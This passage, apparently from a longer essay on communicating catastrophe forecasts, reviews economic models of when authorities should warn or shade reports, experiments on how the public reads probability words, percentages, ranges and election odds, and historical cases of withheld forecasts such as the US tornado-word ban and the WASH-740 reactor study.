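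People who issue warnings may have the opposite incentive. In ten studies with 5,342 participants, *Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) found that people were reluctant to warn about unlikely but very large risks because they expected to be blamed for alarmism and wasted resources if nothing happened. Scoring the forecast for the condition that held would remove some of that blame, but only among people who look at the score.

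### Models of when an authority should warn

So far the forecaster has simply published a number. Economists have also studied what an authority should say when it knows more than the public and wants to influence what people do, usually as a problem of information design. The authority chooses a rule for what to announce given what it knows, and the public interprets each announcement knowing that rule.

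In *Warning Against Recurring Risks*, Alizamir, de Véricourt and Wang model an agency, such as the World Health Organization, that receives early information about recurring harmful events. A stakeholder, such as a member state, lacks this information but can take precautions. The agency's reputation is the stakeholder's belief about how accurate the agency's information is. The agency wants the stakeholder to respond correctly to the present threat, but also wants to keep its reputation so that the stakeholder will respond to later ones.

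The two aims can conflict, and the agency sometimes does better by misreporting a threat. When its reputation is low, it downplays the risk, and does so more as its reputation improves. It sometimes exaggerates when its reputation is high, and does so more as its reputation worsens. It discloses everything it knows only when its reputation is between these two ranges. Alizamir and colleagues suggest that this could explain some real false alarms and omissions. The result depends on the threat recurring, because an agency that would never need to warn again would have no reason to protect its reputation.

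*Informing the Public about a Pandemic*, by de Véricourt, Gurkan and Wang, models a different conflict. A government knows whether an epidemic is mild or severe, and each member of the public decides whether to stay at home. People stay at home if the burden of doing so, which varies from person to person, is less than the expected harm from going out. That harm rises with the expected severity and with the share of other people who are out. The government wants to minimize a weighted sum of the damage to the economy and to health.

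In the model, a government that gives the economy a very high weight may downplay the epidemic, reporting all mild epidemics and some severe ones as mild. A government that puts health far ahead may exaggerate, sometimes reporting a mild epidemic as severe. At the extremes, the government may do best to disclose nothing. Greater economic inequality makes the government downplay more and exaggerate less. Full disclosure is always best if the economy's weight is between one half and four fifths of the total, and it can be best somewhat outside that range. ESMT Berlin's *When to downplay the severity of COVID-19* (2021) summarised this as full transparency when a government values health and the economy equally, although equal weights are at the lower edge of the range where full disclosure is always best.

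"Downplaying" has an unusual meaning here, because the public knows the government's reporting rule. Suppose half of all epidemics are severe, and the government reports one in four of the severe ones as mild. People who hear "mild" infer a 20% chance that the epidemic is severe, and people who hear "severe" are certain that it is. Averaged over all announcements, they put the chance of a severe epidemic at 50%, which is correct. The rule makes some severe epidemics indistinguishable from mild ones, but it doesn't mislead people on average.

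An authority can get a similar effect without saying anything false. *Disclosure in Epidemics* (Hu and Zhou, 2020) models a hospital system with limited room, which overflows when people expect a disease to be severe enough. People at low risk then take places from people at high risk, because each person ignores the effect on everyone else. Suppose severity runs from 0 to 100, with all levels equally likely, and hospitals overflow once people expect more than 60. If the true severity is 68, the government can announce that it is between 50 and 70 without giving the exact figure. People then expect 60, the middle of that range, and the hospitals fill up without overflowing.

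The downside is that people worry more than they should when the true severity is 52. Hu and Zhou show that the benefit outweighs this downside for a small enough range around the overflow point, so full transparency is never best in their model. The best rule hides a middle range and reveals everything else, including the very worst levels. If the government hid those, it would have to hide many more mild levels to keep the average at 60.

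The timing of a warning can also help prevent a panic. Basak and Zhou (2025), in *Panics and Early Warnings*, study people who may rush to withdraw from something sound, such as a bank, for fear that others will. The best policy in their model is a "timely disaster alert", a commitment to warn promptly whenever disaster is coming. People can then safely wait for the alert, and its absence reassures them. This works only if they trust the authority to warn them in time.

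### When public information lowers welfare

In these models the authority knows the truth, whereas Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, consider announcements that are uncertain. Each person in their model sees a private signal and a public one about the state of the world, and both contain random errors. People want their actions to fit the true state but also to be close to what others do. The second aim is a zero-sum contest, so society as a whole benefits only when actions fit the truth.

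Everyone sees the same public signal, which makes it a good guide to what others will do, so people in the model give it too much weight, even though they are all rational. If the public and private signals are equally precise, each should get half the weight. But if people put three quarters of their concern on matching others, they give the public signal 80%. Any error in it then pushes everyone the same way.

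The table uses their formula, again with a weight of three-quarters on matching others. Precision is one divided by the variance of a signal's error, and the loss is the average squared distance between people's actions and the truth.

| Precision of the public signal, compared with a private one | Loss (no public signal = 1) |
|---|---|
| No public signal | 1.00 |
| One eighth | 1.33 |
| One half | 1.00 |
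| Equal | 0.68 |

A very imprecise public forecast can therefore be worse than none. But if people have no private information, a more precise public forecast always helps. Most citizens who hear about an asteroid are close to that position, but engineers who hear a ministry's forecast about their own reactor are not.

Svensson (2006), in *Social Value of Public Information*, replied that the model supports transparency. Making a public signal more precise lowers welfare only if people care more about matching others than about the truth and the public signal has more than eight times the error variance of a private one. He thought this extremely unlikely for central banks, which put far more resources into their forecasts than any private person does. If the two signals are equally precise, publishing the public one is always better than withholding it.

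Morris, Shin and Tong, in *Social Value of Public Information*, accepted his conclusions but distinguished deciding whether to publish at all from deciding whether to improve a signal people already have. In the table, a public signal must be at least half as precise as a private one for publishing it to be better than publishing nothing. The required precision rises toward that of the private signal as people care more about matching others. They also gave an example in which the public signal repeats an error already present in private ones. A more precise announcement can then do worse than a less precise one that avoids the shared error. This could matter for forecasts built from surveys of experts who have all read the same earlier forecasts.

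James and Lawler (2007), in *Optimal Policy Intervention and the Social Value of Public Information*, found that Morris and Shin's conclusion is considerably stronger if the central bank can also act directly on the economy. The comparison with disasters is imperfect because, although a government can strengthen a flood barrier without announcing its forecast, it has to tell households something to get them to leave.

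### Shading, timing and detail

Shading a forecast means publishing a higher or lower probability than the forecaster believes. The authority in the warning models sometimes downplays or exaggerates, but the models assume that the public knows the rule it follows and corrects for the shading. They don't cover an official who secretly changes 30% to 10% and relies on people not to correct for it. If people find out, the office loses trust, just as it would over a withheld forecast.

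Alizamir and colleagues provide the best argument for shading, because the agency in their model misreports to protect people from later disasters. But its messages work as labels whose meaning the stakeholder understands. A real agency could have much the same effect without giving a false probability, by issuing alerts only above a certain level of risk and publishing that level. It would also struggle to apply the model's results, because whether to shade up or down depends on its reputation, which it cannot measure precisely.

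Real people also handle warnings less consistently than the people in these models. In experiments reported in *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality* (Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee, 2026), participants chose how much to pay for warning signals of different quality. Their choices best fitted a rule of thumb that treats false alarms and missed events as the same kind of error, even when one costs more than the other. The models also leave out journalists, rival forecasters and leaks, any of which could reveal what an authority tried to keep vague. The models can show that a policy would work under stated assumptions, but only field evidence can show how a particular public responds to false alarms.

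Choosing the timing and detail of a forecast is easier to justify, because a forecaster can do it openly. Morris and Shin report that Australia switched from monthly to quarterly trade figures because errors in the monthly ones were making financial markets too volatile. Nobody had to falsify a figure, and people knew when to expect the next one. Publishing a range can be equally honest if the authority explains in advance when it will use one.

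Hu and Zhou begin their paper with a case in which officials were less open. In June 2020 Anthony Fauci, a leading American health official, said that officials had not told people to wear masks early in the COVID-19 pandemic, partly because masks were scarce and health workers needed them. People in Hu and Zhou's model know the disclosure rule before the epidemic starts, whereas Fauci gave the reason after the fact. Officials could have said at the time that masks might help but that hospitals needed them first. Some people would probably have bought masks anyway, and we can't estimate how many from the models.

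## Experiments on how readers understand probabilities

Psychologists have shown readers forecasts and asked what they think the forecasts mean. The answers vary widely, even when the forecast is a single word or number, but some wordings work clearly better than others. The warning models leave out this variation because they assume that people understand every announcement exactly as the authority means it.

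### Probability words

In March 1951 an American intelligence estimate called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked Sherman Kent, who sat on the board responsible for the estimate, what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the official, who had assumed much lower odds. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Kent recalls that he then asked the other board members what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, although they had all approved the wording.

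Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, drew up a table to prevent this. They first matched 11 phrases to 11 levels of probability, but the evidence rarely justified such fine distinctions, and readers would have missed them. The final version had five levels:

| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93%, give or take 6 points |
| Probable | 75%, give or take 12 |
| Chances about even | 50%, give or take 10 |
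| Probably not | 30%, give or take 10 |
| Almost certainly not | 7%, give or take 5 |

They reserved "possible" for events whose odds nobody could estimate, and ruled out phrases such as "serious possibility".

Some colleagues pinned the table to their office walls, and others laughed at it. Kent took most seriously the opponents he called "poets", who argued that a loose phrase can give a rough sense of the odds when the evidence won't support a definite word. They also said that many readers would miss the exact meaning anyway, and Kent admitted this. Senior officials could still rewrite a sentence at the final meeting, and Kent gave up hope of an agreed vocabulary. A survey reported in Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* found general agreement about the meaning of "probable" and its equivalents, but much disagreement about other expressions.

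The table is also weak on rare catastrophes. Its lowest level ends at 2%, so it has no phrase except "impossibility" for the epidemic survey's estimates of 0.3% and 1.5%.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, got its authors to use a standard vocabulary of seven terms, from "exceptionally unlikely" (below 1%) to "virtually certain" (above 99%). *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) tested whether readers understood these terms. In the study, 223 volunteers recruited around the University of Illinois read 13 sentences from the panel's 2007 report, four of them slightly altered. For each sentence, they moved a slider to the probability they thought the report's authors intended. Some volunteers saw only the sentences, others could click to see the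 official definitions, and the rest saw a range of numbers beside each term.

| Term | Official meaning | Median reading, no number in the sentence | Median reading, number beside the term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | below 10% | 33% | 17% |

Printing the numbers reduced the share of estimates outside the official range from 53% to 41%. Letting participants click to see the definitions helped less. Without a number, the typical participant gave "very unlikely" the same 33% as "unlikely", more than three times the official limit for "very unlikely". Some of the sentences contained awkward negatives, such as one calling it very unlikely that heat waves would not become more frequent. These probably explain little of the misreading, because the researchers found no systematic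 differences between sentences that used the same term.

Participants mostly erred towards 50% in their estimates, so the same words can make a remote disaster seem fairly likely and a near-certain one seem avoidable. A quarter of the participants took "very likely" to mean less than 70%.

*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a much larger study that gave the same result, with almost 11,000 responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. One group had the official table, while the other saw the numbers beside each term. In every sample, people read the terms as closer to 50% than the panel intended. Printing the numbers beside the terms improved understanding and made interpretations more similar across languages. According to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, 27% of people interpreted the terms as the panel did, compared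 with 40% when they had the numbers. Adding the numbers is useful and takes only a few characters, but most readers still misinterpreted the terms.

Budescu also wants the panel to redefine its terms to fit ordinary usage. He and his colleagues based new cut-offs on what Americans said they meant by the terms in daily life. About 40% of British and Australian interpretations matched the new definitions, compared with 26% for the official ones. The new definitions might work for climate reports, but they would make the words less useful for rare catastrophes. "Very unlikely" already covers a 9% risk and a 1.5% risk, and a looser definition would cover even more.

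Vague descriptions of the event also cause problems. Budescu and colleagues found that participants interpreted "likely" as a higher probability in a sentence about "the most extreme hot nights" than in one about a four-metre difference in sea level, although the sentences also differed in other ways. A forecast of "a catastrophe" could have the same problem. The epidemic survey avoided it by specifying an event that kills 100,000 people.

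### What a percentage refers to

People can misunderstand a forecast even when it gives a number. For *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow* (2005), Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues asked 750 people in public places in five cities in the autumn of 2002 what a 30% chance of rain tomorrow meant. Participants could answer that it would rain in 30% of the region, for 30% of the time, or on 30% of days like tomorrow. Meteorologists mean the last. About two-thirds of participants in New York chose it, compared with between a fifth and a third in Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens. In all four European cities, the most popular answer was 30% of the time, and people most often picked the correct answer as the worst of the three.

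Several people thought the forecast meant that three meteorologists in ten expected rain, and one woman in Berlin said it meant that 30 of every 100 clouds would be black. Experience with such forecasts helped only a little. People in Amsterdam did not do clearly better than people in Athens, although Dutch forecasts had included rain probabilities since 1975 and the Greek mass media did not use them. People who had lived with such forecasts for more of their lives were only slightly more likely to choose the correct meaning.

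Gigerenzer and colleagues argue that people misunderstand a forecast when it doesn't state its reference class, the set of cases the percentage refers to. They describe a psychiatrist who told patients that Prozac carried a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem. Many thought this meant that something would go wrong in 30–50% of their own sexual encounters. The psychiatrist then began saying that three to five of every ten patients had such a problem, which seemed to worry people less.

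This remedy is harder to apply to an unprecedented event, because there are no similar years to count. A reader could take a 10% chance of a severe epidemic to mean that a tenth of the population will fall ill. The forecaster can at least prevent this misreading by adding that the epidemic will probably not happen, and that the 10% does not describe how severe it would be.

How much the misunderstanding matters depends on the decision. Gigerenzer and colleagues also asked people how high the chance of rain would have to be before they took an umbrella on an hour's errand. The average was only slightly higher for those who understood the forecast (56%) than for those who thought it meant the share of the region that would get rain (51%). Misreading a flood forecast when deciding whether to evacuate could do far more harm, since somebody who expects flooding in 30% of the region may assume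 that the other 70% is safe.

### Small risks and framing

Forecasts of catastrophe often involve probabilities of 1% or less, which writers like to express as "1 in 100" or "1 in 300". People tend to see a risk as higher in this form than when it is written with a larger first number. *1-in-X bias* reports five experiments with 975 adults in which the format led people to overestimate their risk of catching a disease. *The effect of the 1-in-X numerical format on choices* (Pighin, Bogani and colleagues, 2023) describes earlier work in which more people said they would cancel a trip when the risk of infection was written as "1 in 13" than as "10 in 130". Similarly, more people wanted a lottery ticket when the chance of winning was written as "1 in 27" than as "3.7%".

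Those choices were hypothetical, so Pighin and colleagues repeated the test with real money. They gave each of 1,039 online participants £1 and a choice between losing 5 pence for certain and entering a lottery with a 5% chance of losing the whole pound. On average, the two options cost the same. Fewer people entered the lottery when the researchers described the risk as "1 in 20" than when they described it as "5 in 100". The difference remained when the certain loss rose to 6 pence, which made the lottery the better choice on average, but disappeared at 7 pence, when the lottery's advantage was larger.

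Nobody has a settled explanation for this, and another well-known bias works the other way. People choosing between a tray with 3 red jelly beans out of 10 and a tray with 30 out of 100 tend to prefer the larger tray, although the chance of drawing a red bean is the same. One difference is that these people compare two ratios, whereas in most experiments on "1 in X" each person sees only one.

Changes in risk are also harder to follow in the "1 in X" format. The epidemic survey's rise from 0.3% to 1.5% becomes a rise from 1 in 333 to 1 in 67, and the reader has to notice that a smaller second number means a greater risk. The fivefold increase is obvious when the figures are written as "3 in 1,000" and "15 in 1,000". A review of medical research, *Verbal Probability Terms for Communicating Clinical Risk (2024)*, recommends "X in 100" even for low values, and advises against percentages, "1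 in X" and "X in 1,000". That may suit a doctor discussing common side effects, but in an epidemic forecast it would produce "0.3 in 100", and using a larger denominator throughout seems easier to read.

Framing can also change readers' impression of a risk without changing the estimate. A forecaster can describe the same risk as a 1% chance of harm or a 99% chance of safety. In a systematic review of health research, *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, Ancker, Benda and colleagues (2025) concluded that this kind of framing affects how large a risk seems and how people feel about it. Adding an anecdote to a number also affects both, which fits Bostrom's worry about vivid wording. The evidence that presentation changes people's intentions or behaviour is far weaker.

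A forecaster can mislead readers through framing even if every published number is true, and checking the arithmetic would not expose it. The simplest protection is to state both outcomes, as in "1 chance in 100 that it happens and 99 that it does not". This takes more space, and a headline writer can still drop half of it.

### Graphics and headline odds

Pictures that show readers the whole set of possibilities don't always solve these problems. In one experiment, Pighin and colleagues displayed all the lottery tickets and marked the losing ones, but people still avoided the lottery more when they saw 1 losing ticket in 20 than when they saw 5 in 100. Pictures can also add a bias. Ancker and colleagues found that perceptions change when a chart shows icons only for the people harmed.

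The US National Hurricane Center's forecast cone is probably the best-known graphic of this kind. It shows where the centre of a storm is likely to go over the next few days. The Center bases the cone's width on recent forecasting errors, so that the storm's track stays inside about two times in three. The cone does not show the storm's size, and dangerous wind, rain and flooding often reach well beyond its edge. The cone widens with time because later positions are harder to predict, but a reader could easily think that the storm itself will grow. In 2024 the Center began testing a version that also colours inland areas under a storm watch or warning. This shows people outside the cone directly that they are in danger, which they would have to infer if the cone only had better labels.

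The Torino Scale for asteroids and the risk matrices in government reports also give readers a category or a position on a chart. But election forecasters usually publish a single percentage, and experimenters have studied its effects in some detail.

*Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2020) showed 4,151 Americans a forecast for an imaginary Senate race. Some saw the candidate's expected share of the vote, some saw the chance of winning, and some saw both. In this race, an expected 55% of the vote corresponded to an 87% chance of winning, because the polls were unlikely to have overstated the candidate's support by more than five points.

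On average, people who read the 55% figure expected the candidate to get 56.5% of the vote, and those who read the 87% figure expected 64.6%, which would be a landslide. The second group exaggerated the margin but underestimated the candidate's chance of winning, putting it at 69.9% instead of the 87% they had just read.

This is partly because some people confused the two quantities. Of those who saw only the chance of winning, 8.6% gave that number, to within a point, as the expected share of the vote. When the researchers showed both figures, this fell to 2.1%. Adding a margin of error to the vote share did not change people's answers. Forecasters who publish a probability can therefore prevent some confusion by also publishing the quantity that readers are likely to mistake it for. For an epidemic, they might publish both the chance that it happens and the expected number of deaths if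 it does.

Westwood and colleagues then tested whether such odds change what people do. They gave each of 1,171 participants $15 and put them into teams for five rounds of a voting game. Voting cost $1 and raised the team's chance of winning. Each member gained $2 if the team won and lost $2 if it didn't. Before each round, participants saw an expected vote share and a chance of winning, both set at random. Moving the displayed chance of winning 20 points away from even odds reduced voting by 3.4 percentage points, and moving it 40 points away reduced it by 6.9. Changes in the vote share had no detectable effect.

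These players reacted to the odds even when they understood them. The result was much the same for people who did well on a test of probability, and it held after the researchers excluded those who misremembered the figures. Clearer wording would prevent the confusion in the Senate experiment, but it would not stop people from deciding that their vote was unlikely to matter. The researchers also found no difference between teams that were ahead and teams that were behind.

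Forecasters gave Hillary Clinton a 70% to 99% chance of winning the 2016 presidential election, but she lost Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin by less than one percentage point each. Westwood and colleagues suggest that overconfidence among her supporters could have been an important factor. That is possible with such small margins, but we can't tell from the game, because real voters also have party loyalties and a sense of duty, and campaigns urge them to turn out. In American survey data going back to 1952, people who expected one candidate to win easily were about 2.5% less likely to vote, but this is a correlation, and people who care less about politics may also follow the race less closely.

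### Uncertainty and trust

Many experts leave out the uncertainty in their estimates because they fear looking incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested whether that fear is justified in four online experiments with 4,249 people. In the first, 1,122 participants read a short text about British unemployment, India's tigers or global warming. Some saw only a single estimate. Others also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000 unemployed people, or a statement that the true figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

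On a seven-point scale, average trust in the number was 4.52 for the estimate alone, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the vague sentence. Trust in the report's writers was almost identical with and without the range, at 4.58 and 4.55, but fell to 4.19 with the vague sentence. Across all four experiments, the range slightly reduced trust in the number and had no significant effect on trust in its source. The vague sentence reduced both more than the range did.

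The same pattern appeared for immigration, a divisive subject in Britain. People hostile to immigration already trusted the official figures less, but the range affected them no differently from anyone else. The researchers also ran a test on the live BBC News website, where 1,531 readers answered questions about an article on unemployment. Adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to the headline rate of 3.9% made the rate seem less certain but did not reduce trust in the figure, the statisticians or the journalist.

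Adding only the word "estimated" did not make people see the number as uncertain, so the word alone is not enough as a warning. In one experiment, van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of the range and found no significant effect on how uncertain people thought the number was. Readers seem to notice a range without paying much attention to its width.

All these experiments concerned present facts, and people may judge predictions differently. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) tested both facts and predictions during the COVID-19 pandemic. The researchers first showed 10,519 people in 12 countries an estimate that 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care. Adding the range, 10% to 34%, lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale and had no significant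 effect on trust in its source. A vague sentence about uncertainty lowered trust in the number by 0.26 points and trust in the source by 0.12.

They then showed 2,309 people in Britain either the previous week's average daily deaths or a projection for the coming week. The projection was 591 deaths a day, with a range from 371 to 1,081. Including the range did not significantly reduce trust in the figures or the people who produced them, whether the figures described the past or the future. The vague sentence again lowered trust in the numbers, but this time not in the people who produced them.

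However, Kerr and colleagues cite another COVID-19 study in which people expressed less trust in scientists after reading a range for future deaths instead of a single number. In their own experiments, admitting uncertainty never increased trust, although it did in some research on earthquake and climate projections. Forecasters should publish ranges because they are more accurate, and can expect to lose only a little trust by doing so.

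It is less clear how far this applies to rare catastrophes. People in May 2020 were already seeing hundreds of deaths a day and could easily compare a projection for the next week with recent experience. None of these experiments tested a forecast of nuclear war or a disaster caused by AI, for which an honest range might run from 0.1% to 10%. Readers could reasonably take a hundredfold range to mean that the forecasters know very little, and they would then be right to trust the number less.

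### Between the survey and a real warning

Survey participants lose nothing by saying what they would do. About 93% of participants in every group said they would vote in the imaginary Senate race, and the odds clearly reduced voting only in the game, where a vote cost a dollar. Pighin and colleagues found the reverse, an effect of wording that disappeared when the financial difference grew by a penny. A family deciding whether to leave before a flood has far more at stake than participants in either study, since it may have to give up several days' pay or leave animals behind. It also has time to watch what the neighbours do and look for other information, while survey participants usually answer straight after reading one paragraph.

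Experimenters also control exactly what their participants read, whereas in real life other people often rewrite a forecast before the public sees it. An Italian meteorologist told Gigerenzer and colleagues that journalists who receive a percentage turn it into a statement that it will or won't rain, so a better explanation of the percentage would never reach their readers. Official forecasters can also add confusion, as the Dutch meteorological institute did when its website explained a 10–30% chance of rain with the words "almost nowhere", which encourages readers to think the percentage describes how much of the region will get rain.

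A mistaken forecast can also spread before anyone corrects it. On the night of the 2018 congressional elections, the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight briefly gave the Republicans a 60% chance of keeping the House of Representatives because its model handled partial vote counts badly. Westwood and colleagues report that, at the same time, a betting site's odds of the Republicans keeping the House rose above 50% and yields on US government bonds rose for a short time. FiveThirtyEight soon changed its method. The timing suggests that some traders reacted to the 60% figure, but does not prove it.

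Social media can distort a forecast further by separating the number from its explanation. Between August and early November 2016, Twitter users posted 281,661 links to the main election forecasts, about ten times as many as to the main collections of polls. Nobody knows how many people read only the percentage in the post. Researchers could measure how much information is lost by giving a full forecast to working journalists, then testing people who had read only the resulting articles or the posts that linked to them.

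## Forecasts that were withheld or delayed

Some forecasts never reach journalists because the people who hold them decide not to publish them or never get round to it. Outsiders usually learn of them later, through a leak, a lawsuit or an official inquiry. Four well-documented cases concern tornadoes, reactor accidents, radioactive fallout and the American milk supply. Each lets us check whether the reasons for silence were good.

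### The word "tornado"

In 1884 and 1885 John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, issued 57 experimental tornado alerts. The Corps, which then ran the national weather service, banned the word "tornado" from its forecasts after 1886. The chief signal officer justified the ban by saying that the fear caused by a prediction "would eventually be greater than that which results from the tornado itself" (Corfidi 1999, *The Birth and Early Years of the Storm Prediction Center*).

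The civilian Weather Bureau took over in 1890 and kept the ban, partly because its officials knew too little about the upper atmosphere to say which small area a tornado would hit. They also worried about frightening the public. The director of the Oklahoma section complained that residents were fleeing to caves and cellars whenever a thunderstorm appeared, and he believed that damp shelters had killed more people than all the tornadoes in history. Forecasters could still hint at the danger, as they did on the morning of 27 May 1896, when they mentioned "destructive" local storms. A deadly tornado hit St. Louis later that day.

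The Bureau partly lifted its ban on the word "tornado" in 1938. Doswell, Moller and Brooks write in *Storm Spotting and Public Awareness since the First Tornado Forecasts of 1948* that the Bureau allowed the word in warnings, which cover an immediate threat, but not in forecasts. District offices very rarely forecast tornadoes in the 1940s. They thought the public did not understand the purpose of such forecasts, and some towns had come close to panic over rumours of a tornado.

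US Air Force officers issued the first operational tornado forecast in 1948. On 20 March a tornado hit Tinker Air Force Base in Oklahoma without warning, injuring several people and doing more than $10 million of damage. A board of inquiry decided that nobody could have forecast it, but General Fred Borum told two weather officers, Ernest Fawbush and Robert Miller, to find out whether forecasting tornadoes was possible. Five days later the weather charts looked much the same as before the first tornado. According to NOAA, the agency that now runs the National Weather Service, Miller objected that nobody had ever issued an operational tornado forecast, and Borum replied, "You are about to set a precedent." The officers issued the forecast at 2:50 p.m., and crews put aircraft in hangars and moved people to safer places. Shortly after 6 p.m. a second tornado did $6 million of damage but hurt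 nobody.

A base newspaper reported in 1951 that 67 of 75 forecasts made by the two officers' method had come true, according to Tinker Air Force Base's *Tinker Airmen first to predict tornadoes*. The test was lenient, because a forecast area could cover 20,000 square miles or more and a newspaper clipping counted as confirmation. Still, the forecasts were far better than anything the Weather Bureau could offer, and people began asking why the Bureau did not issue tornado forecasts.

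In a July 1950 memo, Weather Bureau chief Francis Reichelderfer told field staff to stop telling reporters that the Bureau did not make tornado forecasts or was not permitted to. But he also wrote that any such forecast should have a "good probability of verification", and the Bureau did not set up a national tornado service for almost two more years.

After tornadoes struck three southern states in early March 1952, word leaked that the Air Force had warned its own bases but not the public. The Air Force, which had been releasing many of its forecasts, responded by forbidding their release, and the ban drew more attention to them. The quarrel over secrecy finally led the Weather Bureau to set up its own forecasting unit that month.

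The unit's first public bulletin, on 17 March, missed two tornadoes that struck north Texas, and nobody reported one in the area it named. Its second, four days later, was much better, although more than 200 people died in the outbreak it covered, partly because communications and local disaster plans were poor. The service survived the early miss. The Storm Prediction Center, which grew out of the unit, says public opposition to tornado forecasts fell significantly in the mid-1950s, thanks to successful forecasts and to safety brochures and talks.

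Nobody knows how many people died because of the ban. The National Severe Storms Laboratory's *Tornado-Related Items* reports that tornadoes killed about 1.8 Americans per million each year until 1925 and only 0.14 per million in 1997. But the decline began a generation before public forecasts did. Doswell and colleagues suggest that an exceptionally deadly tornado in 1925, together with the spread of radio and telephones, may have started it. *Tornado-Related Items* says its author cannot explain the decline, and notes that lightning deaths also fell, although forecasters did little about lightning. The figures show no sign of the harm from fear that the chief signal officer expected, but they include only people killed by tornadoes.

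### The fear of panic

Sociologists began to test the belief in panic at about the time the Weather Bureau was giving it up. In *The Nature and Conditions of Panic* (1954), Enrico Quarantelli concluded that panic flight is rare and tends to happen when people think a way out is closing and feel they face the danger alone. Lee Clarke's *Panic: Myth or Reality?* (2002) reviews some fifty years of disaster research and reaches the same conclusion. Even in the World Trade Center on 11 September 2001, most people did not panic, and many helped strangers. A forecast seldom creates the conditions Quarantelli described, because it usually reaches people while they still have time to get away.

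Officials can do harm when they fear the public. In *Metaphors Matter* (2006), Kathleen Tierney, Christine Bevc and Erica Kuligowski described how exaggerated stories of looting and violence after Hurricane Katrina led New Orleans authorities to move police from rescue work to law enforcement. Tierney calls this sort of reaction "elite panic".

Officials can mistake ordinary prudence for panic. The Oklahomans who annoyed the Weather Bureau by going down to their cellars were doing roughly what its successor, the National Weather Service, now tells people to do during a tornado warning. The near panic over rumours in the 1940s is better evidence for the Bureau's position, but those towns had no official forecast to check the rumours against.

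This research mostly concerns people in immediate physical danger, and covers much less about shoppers or bank depositors, who can do a lot of damage while staying calm. Clay Detlefsen of the International Dairy Foods Association, writing in the National Academies' *Bioterrorism and the Food Supply*, recalls that American mothers threw out apple juice in 1989 after a television report called a chemical used on apples a potent cause of cancer. Some apple farmers went bankrupt. Detlefsen is an industry representative and relies on a hostile account of the campaign against the chemical, but the economic danger is real. People can better judge whether such a reaction is excessive if the forecast clearly states the size of the risk.

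### The fear of false alarms

Fawbush and Miller worried more about being wrong than about causing panic. They thought a false alarm would set back public confidence in forecasting by years and end their careers. The worry is reasonable, because about 75% of tornado warnings in the United States are followed by no tornado in the warned area.

The best-known evidence that false alarms do harm comes from two economists, Kevin Simmons and Dan Sutter, who studied American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. Other things being equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people in places where a larger share of past warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. The result held when they measured false alarms over different areas and periods.

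The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* argues that the terrible season of 2011 confirmed this. Almost 80% of warnings in Birmingham, Alabama, were false, and the forecaster Spann said he had no doubt that the false alarms had killed people. The National Weather Service reached a similar conclusion about Joplin, Missouri. These are informed opinions about single places, and they can't show what residents would have done after fewer false alarms. The statistical study is stronger evidence, but its result could also have another cause. For example, where storms are hard to interpret, forecasters may give more false alarms and also less notice of the real ones.

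Later research has disputed the effect. *Cry Wolf Effect?* compared four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States with each county's actual false alarm record, and concluded that fears of a complacent public may be overblown. The effect is hard to study partly because people disagree about what a false alarm is, as Trainor et al. (2015) found. If a tornado lands ten miles away, a forecaster may count the warning as a success, while somebody who spent an hour sheltering may not. Surveys also record only what people say they do, while casualty figures measure harm more directly. The question is still open, but it would be unwise to assume that false alarms do no harm.

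If false alarms raise deaths by 29%, the highest of Simmons and Sutter's estimates, forecasters should draw smaller warning areas and think harder about marginal cases. Even that estimate does not support the old ban, because without any warnings people would get no notice of the one predicted tornado in four that does arrive.

The finding also concerns warnings that people may hear several times a year and need to act on immediately. A forecast that a large epidemic has a 0.3% chance of starting this year warrants slower preparations, such as stocking vaccine, and is not a false alarm just because no such epidemic starts that year.

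### A worst case without a probability

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, knew roughly how bad a reactor accident could be but had no idea how likely one was. A 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory study known as WASH-740 estimated that a major accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. The AEC called the probability "exceedingly low" and admitted that nobody would ever know it exactly. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) says that opponents of nuclear power loved WASH-740. Dixy Lee Ray, a later chairman of the AEC, called it an "albatross around our necks".

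In 1964 the congressional committee responsible for atomic energy asked for an update to WASH-740. The Atomic Energy Commission was eager to refute the original report, but reactors had grown and held more radioactive material, so the new results were worse. The Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)* gives them as 45,000 deaths, 100,000 injuries and $17 billion of damage.

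The AEC then tried to attach a probability to these figures. A contractor with very little operating data could say only that the chance of a major accident was at most one in 500 per year of reactor operation. With 1,000 reactors, that would allow up to two accidents a year. A second estimate, based partly on judgement, put the chance between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion per year of reactor operation. The contractor's limit was 200,000 times higher than the highest figure in that range. Regulatory staff decided that the estimates were useless, and the AEC published none of it.

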